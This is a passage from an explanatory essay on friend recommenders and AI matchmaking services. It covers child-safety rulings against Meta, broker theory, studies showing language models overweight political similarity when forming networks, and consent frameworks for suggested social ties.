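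The order may change little for now. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that Meta planned to appeal and had no deadline for introducing the measures. The obligations last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Good Morning America that he expected the appeals to take months or years. Biedscheid also refused to appoint an independent monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance every six months. Outsiders who want to check Meta's compliance will have to set up test accounts, as Béjar's team did.

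A separate New Mexico case against Meta ended in October 2026 with a much larger penalty of $25 billion, which legal experts think an appeal court may cut (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). The case concerned misleading statements about who had access to users' data, among other things, but not suggested ties.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the same law that sets the European Union's general duties for recommenders. They call for minors' accounts to be private by default and for recommenders to give more weight to what children say they want than to their tracked behaviour. The second measure would change what children see, but the 2019 problem came from adults' behaviour and appeared on adults' lists. A private account can still appear on a stranger's list unless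 the platform excludes it, which is why the New Mexico order deals with account privacy and recommendations separately. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the law.

### Ties that no recommender should suggest

A better target would not have solved Instagram's problem. If the system had aimed for satisfying friendships instead of engagement, a groomer who was satisfied with his suggestions would still have raised the average across millions of users. Adding a penalty for suggesting minors to adults also works badly. Suppose the score is the chance that someone will follow an account, minus 0.3 if an adult would be following a child. An ordinary adult with a 2% chance of following a particular child scores −0.28, so the suggestion disappears, but a predator with a 60% chance scores 0.30 and still sees it. The penalty removes the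 harmless suggestions first and leaves those shown to the adults most likely to follow children.

Some suggestions should therefore be ruled out before any scoring begins, most clearly those of minors to adults they don't know. The possible harm is severe and falls on someone who had no say, and the software cannot tell a kind stranger from a dangerous one. The ban does have drawbacks. A pupil who turns 18 will stop seeing younger classmates among the suggestions, and supportive adults may have more trouble finding teenagers who have few sympathetic people nearby. But classmates can search by name, and the order does not stop Instagram from suggesting adults' accounts to teenagers, who can then make contact first. Groomers could also exploit that gap, so Meta would still need its system for spotting suspicious adults.

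How well any such rule works depends on how accurately the platform knows people's ages. If an adult registers as a 15-year-old, the software will suggest other 15-year-olds to them. Biedscheid ordered Meta to improve its age estimates but acknowledged that the measures were "far from ideal or sufficient", partly because federal privacy law limits the data that companies can collect from children under 13.

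Private connections need a different kind of rule. A platform can exclude minors by age, but to exclude a psychiatrist's patients it would have to know who they were, and collecting that information would be a worse intrusion than the suggestion. It can instead restrict the evidence it uses, for example by suggesting people from phone numbers only when each person has the other's number. Two patients who have never met would then no longer appear on each other's lists because of their psychiatrist. She and a patient could still be suggested to each other if they had exchanged numbers, so she would also need a setting that keeps her off everybody's list. The rule would mainly hurt new users, who have few friends on the platform and depend most on address books to find people they know.

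## AI matchmakers and introduction services

Instagram suggested children's accounts to adults without asking the children. A newer kind of service asks people whom they would like to meet, looks for a match, and often puts two people in touch only if both agree. Such a service is a broker, like Eve in the ten-person office. Most of these services are businesses, so who pays them, and for what, affects which ties they make.

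### From interview to introduction

Boardy is a voice agent, meaning software that holds spoken conversations, and it introduces startup founders to investors, customers and recruits. New members tell it over the phone what they are working on, and it searches the people it has already spoken to for someone who fits. According to Boardy's *Warm intros to investors, customers, talent and jobs*, it has spoken to over 286,000 people and made more than 336,768 introductions. That is about 2.4 introductions per person, if each introduction joined two members.

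Boardy advertises a count of introductions that includes those that lead to nothing. Members paid nothing as of March 2026, according to the consultancy Solanasis (2026), which reviewed the company's terms. Venture capital funded the company, including an $8 million round that Creandum led in January 2025 (Creandum, *The AI Superconnector*). The network grew out of the contacts of Boardy's co-founder Andrew D'Souza, who knew investors, founders and creators. It therefore mostly adds ties within the start-up world and offers little to people outside it, such as a baker looking for a bank loan.

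The investor Martin Tobias built a rival tool, Investor Match, to help companies he had already funded raise more money. Any founder can now use it for $20 (Schlosser 2026, *Longtime investor Martin Tobias says no to 99% of startups*). The fee gives Tobias a reason to please all founders, but he also profits when companies he has funded raise money from the same investors.

Friendship services mostly arrange groups. Real Roots organises activities for women, and Timeleft seats strangers together for dinner. 222, which began as a college research project, matches people for activities such as yoga or collage-making. According to *Americans are paying $290 to meet strangers* (Herbst, 2026), it chooses matches using machine-learning models trained on members' feedback after each meetup.

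AI dating services rely on long interviews. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes Marie Lansley, who spent about 15 minutes telling the app Known about her upbringing and past relationships. Weeks later it sent her a match, with a written summary of why the two might suit each other. The match was not her type, and she did not want to pay the $15 fee to meet.

The Chinese app Liangpei asks users for a 20-minute call, according to *他做了款“AI红娘”，想让真诚的人“脱单”* (Chen Yulong, China Youth Daily, 2026). Its software turns their answers into short biographies and compares these to find couples. In the first two months, about 60% of people gave up before they finished signing up. The founder, Zeng Xinxun, thinks this makes the app better for those who stay. He has since added five questions, including whether the person wants a long-term relationship. The app closes if someone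 answers "no" to any of them, so Liangpei shapes its network partly by turning people away.

### A government that wants marriages

In 2024 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government launched a matchmaking app, Tokyo Enmusubi. Applicants must prove that they are single, document their income, attend an interview and sign a statement that they are looking for someone to marry. They answer a questionnaire about their values, and AI uses the answers to propose partners. The government focused on marriage because Tokyo's fertility rate had fallen below one child per woman in 2023, and only about 2% of births in Japan are outside marriage.

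Tokyo's service has the least reason of these to keep its users single, because the government wants them to marry. But couples who live together happily without marrying do not count towards its target. The rule on income protects users from lies, but it also makes it easier for them to choose partners by income, which could lead to more marriages between people with similar incomes.

Tokyo could test how well its marriage app works by admitting some applicants by lottery, asking the rest to wait, and comparing how many in each group marry. Counting marriages among users is not enough, because people who gather official certificates to join would probably marry more often than others anyway, and some would have met a spouse on a commercial app.

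| Service | What users pay | When the operator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Boardy | Nothing, as of March 2026 | When its network grows enough to attract investors or support later fees |
| Investor Match | $20 | When founders use it, or when the owner's companies raise money |
| 222 | $22 a month, plus activities | When members keep subscribing |
| Real Roots | $290 in one reported case | When women join a group or pay for it to continue |
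| Known | $15 to meet a match | When two people agree to a first meeting |
| Tokyo Enmusubi | 11,000 yen for two years | When users marry |

### When a good match ends the subscription

Herbst points out that friendship services have an awkward business model, because customers who make real friends may no longer need them. As an invented example, if 5% of 222's members left each month for reasons such as moving away, the average member would stay 20 months and pay $440 in subscriptions. If better matching led another 5% to leave each month because they had found friends, the average stay would fall to ten months and the average total paid to $220. The company could make up the loss if each member who left after finding friends brought in one new member, which is possible because people do recommend services that have worked for them.

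This conflict can affect members even if a company never holds back good matches on purpose. It could test two versions of its software and keep the one whose members subscribe for longer, without learning why they stayed. The choice of feedback also matters. If 222's models learn mainly from how much people enjoyed an evening, they will favour lively guests, who may not be the ones people call six months later.

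Companies can reduce the conflict by changing what they charge for. Real Roots lets groups that get along pay for further meetups, so it earns more when its introductions work. 222 is building tools to help members plan their next meetup together. Known, by contrast, charges for each first date, so it earns ten times as much from a member who has ten disappointing ones as from a member who meets a spouse on the first. Traditional marriage agencies in Japan often charge a fee when a client gets engaged, which rewards the result the client came for.

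### Why it pays to stand in the middle

Brokers can also profit from their position between two parties. In 1908 the German sociologist Georg Simmel wrote that when a third person joins a pair, the third may mediate between the other two or gain from their separation, as a buyer gains when two sellers compete. He called a third person who gains this way the *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. Some create the division themselves, which he called divide and rule.

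The American sociologist Ronald Burt built a theory of careers on this idea in *Structural Holes* (1992). A structural hole is a gap between people who are not tied to each other but could be useful to each other. Someone whose contacts lie on both sides of the gap hears news earlier and from more varied sources, and can decide what to pass on, when and to whom. Burt measures how little of this freedom a person has with an index called constraint:

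constraint = sum, over all contacts, of (direct share + indirect share)²

The direct share is the part of a person's time that goes to a contact, and the indirect share is the part that leads back to the same contact through mutual friends. Suppose everyone in the office divides their time equally among their friends. Eve gives Farid a third of her time, and none of her other friends know him, so he adds (1/3)², or 0.11, to her constraint. Cara gets a third of Eve's time directly and another ninth through Dan, so she adds (1/3 + 1/9)², or 0.20. Dan adds 0.17, for a total of 0.48. Ben also has three friends, but they are closer to one another, and his constraint is 0.72.

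In a 2004 study of managers at a large American electronics company, Burt found that those whose contacts spanned structural holes tended to have higher pay, better evaluations, and ideas that senior managers rated as more valuable. The study could not rule out that able people are better at building such networks.

Other researchers have found a benefit in closing the holes. In 2005 David Obstfeld, who studied innovation at a car maker, described a broker he called the *tertius iungens*, or "third who joins", who introduces people or helps them work together. Employees who habitually did this were more involved in innovation, and so were those whose contacts knew one another. Unlike Burt's broker, who would rather keep Cara and Farid apart, Obstfeld's would introduce them and benefit from what they do together.

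If everyone tries to be a broker, the advantage can disappear. In a model by Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt (2008), people keep changing their ties to reduce their constraint. The most stable result is usually two equal groups in which each person has ties to everyone in the other group and no one in their own. In an office of ten, each person would have five friends who did not know one another. Everyone's constraint would be 0.2, which is lower than Eve's but gives no one an advantage over the others.

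Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2007) found that the shape of a network depends on how many ties each person can keep up. In their model, two people who do business create one unit of value, which they split equally with any go-between they cannot do without. If there is no limit on ties, the network tends towards a star, in which everyone is linked only to one central person. With ten people, the central person earns 16.5 units and the others about 3.2 each, before the cost of keeping up ties. If people can keep up only a few ties, the network tends towards a ring. Everyone then has two routes to everyone else, so nobody is indispensable, and each of the ten people earns 4.5 units before the cost of ties.

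### A broker with 286,000 clients

Human brokers have time to keep up with only so many people, which limits how far any one of them can dominate. Software has no such limit, so a star network, with one broker at the center, is the more likely outcome. A broker's constraint is lower when its contacts are less connected to one another. If none of Boardy's 286,000 members knew one another, its constraint would be 1/286,000, or practically zero.

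Boardy can also make introductions without giving up its position as a broker. When Eve introduces Cara to Farid, she is no longer the only bridge between the floors. Boardy, by contrast, has introduced roughly one in 121,000 of the about 41 billion possible pairs of its members. It can therefore act as Obstfeld's joiner in every introduction and still be Simmel's third across the network.

Boardy also has information that no member has. It may know which founders are running out of money and which investors are in a hurry, while each member knows only what they have told it and whom they have met through it. Boardy could use this to sell investors an early look at founders or to put paying customers at the top of the list. Solanasis found no sign of either in the terms, but it did find that Boardy may introduce fees with notice and that its sign-up process offered users the option to "Hire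 Boardy as a Venture Partner". If Boardy works for one side of an introduction, it should at least tell the other side.

Competition would weaken a broker's position, since members who use two brokers have two routes to each other. Repeating a 20-minute interview with a rival is easy, but a new service has few people to introduce. Liangpei tells newcomers how many people in their city joined before them and admits that it may not yet have anyone suitable. As the largest service gains members, they find it harder to do without it.

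A published matching rule would leave the operator less discretion. The best-known such rule is deferred acceptance. People on one side propose to their first choice, and those on the other side hold the best offer so far and reject the rest. Anyone rejected proposes to their next choice, and this repeats until nobody has an offer left to make. The result is stable, meaning no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they have.

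*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studies large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, that seek matches on behalf of others. Matching these agents by set rules generally produced more stable and efficient results than letting them negotiate freely. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully more often than human subjects had under comparable rules. However, such rules require people to rank possible partners in advance, which is reasonable for schools or jobs, but few people can rank strangers as future friends.

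### What the two yeses cover

Boardy uses double opt-in, meaning it proposes a match to both members and introduces them only after both accept. If either declines, neither receives the other's phone number or email address.

The rule covers only that step. Solanasis's summary of the terms and privacy policy lists much that happens outside it:

- Completing the first phone call adds a person to the pool of possible matches.
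- Potential matches can see a member's public LinkedIn details before anyone has accepted an introduction.
- Staff can read members' conversations with Boardy, and outside AI companies may process them.
- Boardy may share scrambled phone numbers and email addresses with Meta to target advertising.
- It keeps profiles and matching data for two years after a member deletes their account, and records of communications for three.

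A member can refuse every introduction and still have had their profile shown to strangers. Known's written summaries of why two people suit each other also reveal something about each person to the other before they agree to meet.

People who use group services agree to an outing without choosing whom they will meet. One Real Roots customer joined eight other women at a brewery, a group with 36 possible pairs, and none of the women had chosen any of the others. Meeting in a public place with other people around is a much smaller commitment than a private date. The next section discusses whether two people's agreement is enough when their tie also affects others.

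Double opt-in also affects the shape of the network, because it compounds people's preferences. Suppose members accept 60% of suggested people who share their politics and 30% of those who don't. If only one person had to accept, suggestions within a political camp would be twice as likely to become ties as suggestions across camps. When both must accept, the chances are 36% and 9%, a fourfold difference. This is no reason to drop the rule, but a service that wants its members to mix would have to account for the effect when choosing whom to suggest.

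### How language models choose people's friends

A matchmaking service that lets a language model choose introductions may group people by politics more than they would group themselves. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) gave six models descriptions of 50 invented Americans, listing each person's gender, age, race, religion and politics. The models took the role of one person at a time and picked friends from the list. The resulting networks resembled real ones in density and clustering, but politics influenced the choices more than any other trait, and the networks were more politically divided than real ones. Adding hobbies and interests to the descriptions did not fix this, because the models had invented interests that matched political stereotypes.

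Small changes in the instructions can change which trait most influences the ties a model creates. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) produced 192 networks with three versions of GPT-4.1. Politics usually had the most influence, but age usually did when a model generated the whole network at once. Writing the instructions in Hindi sharply changed the tendency to connect people of the same religion, though the people described were the same.

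Models also favour people who already have many ties. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asked four models to choose contacts for newcomers to a growing network. When the models were given only the number of connections each member had, they mostly picked the best-connected members. When they were also given a personal trait, they weighed it against popularity. The network split most when that trait was politics or religion.

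Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, compared the models' choices with what real people had reported. They based 100 profiles on respondents to an American survey, who had rated on a five-point scale how many of their friends and relatives were Democrats or Republicans. Three of the five models separated the parties too much, in the worst case by more than a point. The other two mainly gave people, including Republicans, too few Republican friends. When the researchers kept only the ties that both sides had chosen, as double opt-in does, every model's network separated the parties more clearly.

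These results are a warning for matchmakers, but they do not show how any deployed service behaves. The researchers used older and mostly small models, not the strongest ones of late 2026. They also described people with a handful of labels, whereas Liangpei collects about 2,000 Chinese characters from each user and 222 learns from what members report after meeting. Predicting who would become friends is also a different task from deciding who should meet. In Tonin's study, several models came closer to the survey when they judged one pair at a time, which is more like what a matchmaker does, but the networks they produced that way rarely had a realistic shape.

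Politics may soon matter more in these services. Liangpei plans to ask its users every day for their views on subjects such as the economy, family and the news. If its software gives shared views too much weight, it will pass over couples who would have got on, and feedback can't correct the mistake because those couples will never meet. A company could check for this by changing only the political views in a copy of a profile and seeing whether the matches change. It could also introduce a few pairs that its software had ranked low.

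*Love First, Know Later* (2025) tries to predict romance by having language models play two people and simulate the course of their relationship. The system learns from the simulated conversations which couples would choose each other. The researchers first tested it on speed-dating and divorce data. They also prove that its predictions approach the best possible matching as the simulated people come to behave like the real ones, but the proof doesn't show how closely a model can imitate someone after a 20-minute call.

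Even an accurate prediction of people's preferences can be a poor guide to whom they should meet. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) simulated a marriage market in which male agents' judgements of a partner were most closely linked to appearance, and female agents' judgements to housing, income and education. The researchers wanted the agents to reflect real preferences and compared them with a model based on earlier research. But a matchmaker that ranked candidates this way would rarely show women poor men, even though some women might like them.

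### Do the matches last?

The companies' best evidence comes from pleased customers. The Real Roots customer at the brewery expected most of the women she met to be lifelong friends, but Herbst notes that others have complained of awkward, forced evenings. These accounts don't show how many ties last, or how many friends the same people would have made without the service.

In *Inefficient Social Disconnection*, Anders and Pallais (2025) report a field experiment at Harvard. They organised a quiz for doctoral students on four Tuesday evenings in October 2019. Students could join a team that a friend had put together or ask the organisers to place them with strangers. There was room for only half of those who signed up, so the economists chose participants by lot and used the rest as a comparison group.

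On teams that friends had organised, teammates who had not been friends beforehand were 20 percentage points more likely to be friends four months after the quiz than similar pairs who had missed out, and 15 points more likely to be texting each other. Strangers whom the quiz organisers had put together were no more likely to form lasting friendships than strangers who had missed out.

The students chose their type of team, so those who asked for strangers may have differed in ways that made friendship less likely. Anders and Pallais found that observable differences did not explain the gap. But only 15% of participants asked for a team of strangers, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. All the participants were doctoral students at one university, and someone who pays $22 a month to meet people may try harder to keep in touch than these students did.

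The economists explain the result with a short model. Two people start with a chance α of being a good match. They spend time together and get an impression, which is right with probability σ. After a good impression, the chance that they really are a good match is:

ασ / (ασ + (1 − α)(1 − σ))

Two people who have been introduced meet again only if, after their first impressions, the chance that they are a good match is higher than the value they place on spending their time some other way. As an invented example, suppose impressions are right 80% of the time and the alternative is worth 0.5. If a mutual friend introduces two people with a 30% chance of being a good match, a good impression raises that to 63%, and they meet again. If an organiser introduces two people with a 10% chance, an equally good impression raises it to only 31%, so they don't meet again even though they enjoyed the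 evening.

In these terms, an AI matchmaker is meant to raise α without a mutual friend. The 20-minute interviews and the feedback after each meetup are useful if they help software guess as well as a friend would. The closest thing to a test so far is Hung and colleagues' two-month study, in which chat partners chosen by an algorithm improved people's moods, but the study did not follow the friendships. A company could run a much better test by matching some members at random and asking everyone four months later whom they still see.

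More time together also helps. In the invented example, a second good impression would raise the strangers' chance from 31% to 64%, enough for them to continue. Similarly, Danish students whose assigned social groups met for a semester kept some of those ties. Real Roots' repeated meetups are therefore more likely to work than a single dinner, even with the same matching software.

Friends may be good at introductions, but they make few of them. In a survey by Anders and Pallais, 72% of people said they had friends they could connect, but only 5% had done so in the past month. Hosting takes effort, and most people would find it distasteful to pay a friend for an introduction. Companies can charge for introductions, which is one reason they exist, but they know their customers less well than a friend does. Anders and Pallais suggest giving people an occasion to bring their own friends together,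 as Britain's Big Lunch does by helping people invite their neighbours to a meal on a set weekend. A service like 222 could do something similar by letting members bring two friends who have never met.

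## Whose agreement a new tie needs

Boardy introduces two people only after both have said yes, and most friends don't ask both people first. Suppose the firm in the ten-person office buys a similar service, which suggests that Cara and Farid meet, and both accept. By then the software has worked out whom each of them knows and has described each to the other. The firm may also have set it to create as many friendships between the floors as possible, without telling anyone. Cara and Farid agreed to meet, but neither they nor the other eight people in the office had a say in the rest.

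### Four things a person can agree to

Agreement to a suggested tie can cover four different things:

- Being profiled: software may collect or infer facts about the person, including whom they know.
- Being shown: software may put the person's name or description in front of others.
- Being put in touch: a particular person may contact them.
- Being moved towards a pattern: software may choose their suggestions so that the whole community's ties take a certain shape.

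People can reasonably want some of these without the others. A founder might want investors to see her profile but decline every introduction this month. Cara might be glad to meet Farid and still object to a plan to merge the floors.

Double opt-in covers only the introduction, because the service profiles people and shows them to each other first, as Boardy does. It also doesn't settle the overall pattern of ties. In an invented example, a service has 1,000 members in two equal political camps, and members accept half of all suggestions, whichever camp the other person is in. The software proposes 8,000 pairs, and both people accept in a quarter of them, which makes 2,000 ties. If the software draws 90% of its pairs from within a camp, 200 of the new ties cross between camps. If it draws half from within a camp, 1,000 do. Both people approved every tie in either case, and members would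 have accepted just as often under either rule, so their answers can't count as approval of one pattern over the other.

Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2022) list four conditions for valid consent in *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent*. A person must understand the agreement, enter into it without coercion, do so knowingly and intentionally, and authorise a specific course of action. They argue that social platforms' terms of service fail all four. The terms are too technical for most readers, people who refuse them lose touch with friends, users click "agree" out of habit, and the wording is broad enough to allow almost anything. A court may enforce such a contract even if the user never understood it, but in research ethics consent requires understanding. LinkedIn could therefore have the better legal case even if its critics were right about consent.

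A service could ask about profiling, showing and its overall aim when someone joins and again when any of them changes, and ask about contact at each suggestion. If it asked about all four every time, people would soon stop reading the questions and click "agree" out of habit.

### The two people in the suggestion

Anyone who receives a suggestion can ignore it, so asking for their agreement takes almost no effort. But they usually don't know why the suggestion was made. The firm could add a line to Cara's screen explaining that it is showing her people from downstairs because it wants the floors to mix. Knowing the reason would let people refuse on that basis, and some would. Others would not mind, just as the bots that cut ties with defectors still worked when players knew which offers came from bots.

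People suggested as new ties usually find out later, if at all. Merriman (2014), in *Ethical Issues in the Employment of User-generated Content as Experimental Stimulus*, describes a similar gap in social media experiments. After a 2014 Facebook study of users' moods, critics objected that the people whose reactions the researchers measured had not agreed to take part. The researchers also used posts by other users, whom research rules did not treat as subjects. Merriman argues that these writers have an interest in how others use their posts, especially when the audience is their own friends. A recommender similarly uses one person's profile to produce a response in someone else.

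Merriman proposes asking the writers for permission but concedes that this would be hard with millions of users. A standing setting would be easier for suggestions. Farid could let the software show him to colleagues but not to clients, or to nobody. New members would then have fewer people to meet, and far fewer if the software hid everyone until they changed the setting. Showing people unless they object is defensible on a site for job seekers. The software should wait for consent where being found can hurt someone, and no setting is enough to allow suggestions between children and adults they don't know.

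### Contacts whom someone else names

Network researchers have long had to deal with people in Eve's position. If they ask Cara to list her friends, Eve ends up in the data without having agreed to anything. Tubaro, Ryan and Casilli, in *Social Network Analysis*, explain why the usual protections work badly here. Researchers need names to match what the two people in a tie report about each other, so they can't remove the names until afterwards. Even then, colleagues can often recognise the most central or most isolated person in a diagram. Someone who refused to take part may stand out by being missing.

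The problem grows when one person's permission opens up other people's data. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica paid online workers to take a survey and give it access to their Facebook profiles. Through those profiles, the firm also obtained information about the workers' friends, who had not agreed and did not know. Refusing to share one's own data offers limited protection. Lovato and colleagues cite an estimate by Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) that data from a person's contacts alone can give software about 95% of the accuracy it could achieve in predicting that person's online activity.

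At work, the results may also reach someone with power over the people in them. *Ethical implications of network data in business and management settings* (Cronin, Perra and colleagues, 2021) discusses proposals by Borgatti and Molina (2005), who observed that managers typically allow network research only if they receive the results with names attached. Borgatti and Molina proposed a contract stating which data the managers will see and which decisions they may base on it. Employees would receive these terms with their consent form, along with sample diagrams, because few people realise how much a researcher can learn by combining everybody's answers. For example, a diagram could show that an employee has only two friends at the office, which she might not want her manager to know when he is choosing whom to promote.

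Cronin and colleagues doubt that a better consent form is enough, because an employee who fears the manager can't refuse freely, and the researcher depends on the manager for access. In one of their projects, on a new system for sharing knowledge, they asked ordinary staff about the change beforehand and went ahead only once assured that it was broadly welcome. Asking staff takes time and may end a project, but it lets people object together before anyone collects names.

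None of this gives Eve a right to stop Cara and Farid from becoming friends, even though their friendship affects her. Burglars would surely refuse to consent to an experiment that puts street lights in some neighbourhoods to reduce crime, but nobody thinks their refusal should settle the matter. Eve has a better claim over the information in her own contacts, and she could reasonably object if software found Farid for Cara by reading Eve's address book.

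### When the aim is to change a group

Medical researchers often randomise whole villages, schools or hospital wards in cluster randomised trials. A person can hardly avoid a poster campaign in their own town the way they can refuse a pill. *The Ottawa Statement* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives ethical guidance for these trials. A panel of 19 experts agreed it after a five-year research project.

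The Statement counts someone as a research participant if the trial is meant to treat them, if it directly targets their surroundings, or if researchers interact with them or obtain private information that identifies them in order to collect data about them. Participants must normally give informed consent, but an ethics committee can waive this if the study would not be feasible otherwise and the risk is no greater than that of daily life.

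Under these criteria, Eve's status in the office example depends on the firm's aim. If the firm only wants to find Cara a useful contact, Eve is not a participant in the introduction. If it wants to merge the floors, it is deliberately changing everybody's surroundings, and Eve has a good claim to be a participant. The criteria would therefore protect people more when an organiser declares a target shape than when it produces the same shape without admitting to any aim. For recommenders, it would be better to consider the likely effect as well as the aim.

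The rule on waivers has a similar weakness. A platform with millions of users could easily show that asking them all is not feasible, and meeting a stranger is an ordinary risk of daily life. If a committee judged each suggestion separately, almost any recommender would qualify for a waiver. But Weijer and colleagues warn that a trial can pose little risk to each individual and still pose a significant risk to the group, so the committee would also have to examine the overall pattern of suggestions.

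The Statement also limits who can speak for a group. A head teacher may permit researchers to work in a school if the role carries that authority and the school's members accept it. But the head may not consent on behalf of each pupil, because the head does not know every pupil's values and the pupils can still decide for themselves. By this standard, the Air Force Academy's leaders could permit an experiment on its squadrons but could not consent for the students. A platform's executives have an even weaker claim to speak for its users, since few users would accept a company speaking for them about their friendships.

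When a trial could substantially affect a group's interests, the Statement recommends consulting its members, for example through public meetings or advisory boards. Researchers may decline the group's suggestions if they have good reasons, so the group has no veto. Consultation also takes time, and the people who participate may not be those with the most to lose.

Researchers also have substitutes for asking each person in advance about each experiment, and a platform could adapt them:

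- Members could agree beforehand to a class of experiments, such as any test of friend suggestions that uses no health data.
- They could choose someone they trust to learn the details and decide for them, which helps when knowing the purpose would change how people behave.
- The company could ask a sample of similar people whether they would agree, and drop the plan if many would not.
- It could ask afterwards whether it may use people's data, although this cannot undo a friendship or bring back a lost one.

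### People outside the trial and people nobody suggests

*Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications about the Statement and found 24 questions it left open. One concerns "research bystanders", people who are affected by a trial but are not participants in it. In a trial that releases mosquitoes to study dengue, the people who give blood samples are participants, while neighbors who only encounter the mosquitoes are bystanders. The ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argues that bystanders deserve protection too, because harming them can destroy the cooperation that research depends on. Goldstein and colleagues recommend that the Statement's forthcoming update define bystanders and set out what researchers owe them.

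The villagers who were unlikely to borrow but lost ties after a lender arrived were in a similar position. A consent form would not have protected them, because nobody could have told them in advance which friendships were at risk. Community consultation could at least have warned people that some ties might weaken. Measuring ties among people outside the programme, and stopping or changing the programme if too many disappear, would protect them better.

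A recommender also leaves some people out by rarely suggesting them. Asking their permission makes little sense, because every list of ten names omits almost everybody. The Ottawa Statement's rule for people who do not receive the treatment under study is a more useful comparison. They count as participants if those who receive it do, and the trial may not deprive them of effective care they would otherwise have had. A platform could likewise check whether a new ranking leaves anyone with far fewer invitations than before, and tell members how often it shows them to others. LinkedIn's guaranteed minimum protects people in a similar way without asking them anything. The drawback is that other members see some suggestions they are less likely to accept.

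### Permission that depends on other people

Lovato and colleagues propose "distributed consent", in which a person agrees to share data only with contacts who also protect it. They define it through numbered privacy settings:

- At 0, a user shares data with all their contacts and is open to outside apps.
- At 1, the user still shares with all contacts but keeps outside apps out.
- At 2, the user shares only with contacts whose setting is at least 1.
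- At any higher setting N, the user shares only with contacts whose setting is at least N − 1.

Suppose Farid's setting is 0, Eve's is 2, and an intruder takes over Farid's account. Eve does not share with Farid, so the intruder can't read her data from his account. But if Cara's setting is 1 and Ben's is 0, an intruder in Ben's account can read Cara's data and use it to guess things about Eve. A setting of 2 protects people from an intruder who sees one step away from a captured account, but not necessarily from one who can infer things about people two steps away.

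Lovato and colleagues tested settings 0 to 2 against the more capable observer, in simulations based on anonymised Facebook friendships. They assumed that a third of users cared about privacy and chose setting 1 or 2, while everyone else stayed at 0. The observer controlled 1% of the accounts at setting 0, which was enough to observe nearly everyone under ordinary settings. Distributed consent made little difference when only a few users adopted it. Once about one user in five had adopted it, the number of observed accounts fell sharply, and when a third had, it protected close to half of all accounts. Those settings blocked only about 22% of the flow of data, and most of the protected accounts could still reach one another. Some people who had not adopted distributed consent also gained a little protection.

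The benefit mostly vanished when people used two platforms with unrelated settings, because the observer could move between them. Lovato and colleagues propose a "consent passport" that applies one set of preferences everywhere. In the simulation, the share of protected people exceeded the share of blocked data only when at least about 95% of those using distributed consent also had the passport. They assumed that settings were unrelated to how many contacts a person had. They acknowledge that their scheme does not solve the problems of understanding and fatigue.

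The scheme governs data flow, and nobody appears to have tested it on suggested ties. But a platform could adapt it by basing a suggestion on a shared contact only if that contact allows it. The psychiatrist whose patients appeared on one another's lists could then stop the platform from using her as a reason to suggest them to each other.

It would also give brokers a lot of power. In the office, only four friend-of-friend suggestions would connect people on different floors. If Eve refused to serve as a link, the software could no longer suggest Farid to Cara or Dan, so two of the four would disappear. If Farid refused too, none would be left. Two people out of ten could thus keep a friend-of-friend recommender from suggesting any tie between the floors. Eve's refusal should therefore cover only evidence that comes from her. The software could still introduce Cara to Farid because they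 both play chess.

### A trial in which people redrew their own networks

*Restructuring personal networks with a Motivational Interviewing social network intervention* (Kennedy, Osilla and colleagues, 2022) describes a small trial in Los Angeles that let people choose how to change their own ties. The participants were adults who had just moved from homelessness into supported housing and had used alcohol or drugs harmfully in the past year. Friends from the street could be both their main support and their main reason to drink. All 49 participants gave written consent, and the researchers randomly assigned 25 to the new programme and 24 to the usual help from a case manager.

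People in the programme could have four sessions, two weeks apart. A facilitator asked each person who they had recently spent time with, then showed them diagrams of their network that highlighted who was central, who supported them and who was involved in their drinking or drug use. The two discussed the diagrams in the style of motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The participant decided what to do about each contact.

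Interviewers asked participants to name 20 adults in their lives and say which of them knew each other, once before the programme and again three months later. The interviewers did not know which group each participant was in. The researchers combined each person's two lists into one network and compared the groups. They focused on the 28 participants from the housing organisation that had helped design the programme, then added 13 from another.

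| Average per participant | Main sample (28): usual help | Main sample (28): programme | Full sample (41): usual help | Full sample (41): programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density among the contacts | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Separate clusters of contacts | 7.7 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Contacts dropped | 9.5 | 7.5 (not significant) | 8.1 | 7.1 (not significant) |
| Contacts kept | 6.2 | 9.9 (not significant) | 7.6 | 10.6 (not significant) |

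The contacts of people in the programme formed fewer separate clusters in both samples, but the networks were significantly denser only in the main sample. The analysis adjusted for how many contacts people had at the start but not for how well those contacts knew each other, so some of the difference may have existed before the programme. The method may also have exaggerated the difference, because interviewers could not ask whether someone on only the first list knew someone on only the second. This omission lowers the measured density of networks that changed more.

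Participants in the programme mainly changed what they did with the people they kept in their networks, and if anything they cut off fewer people than the others did. In the full sample, they stopped drinking with an average of 3.2 of the contacts they kept, compared with 1.2 for people who had the usual help. The share of recent drinking partners in their networks was 13 percentage points lower than in the other group in the main sample, but the difference was not significant in the full sample. They did not gain more support. Kennedy and colleagues call the results preliminary because they ran many tests on few people, relied on participants' own reports, and followed them for no more than three months.

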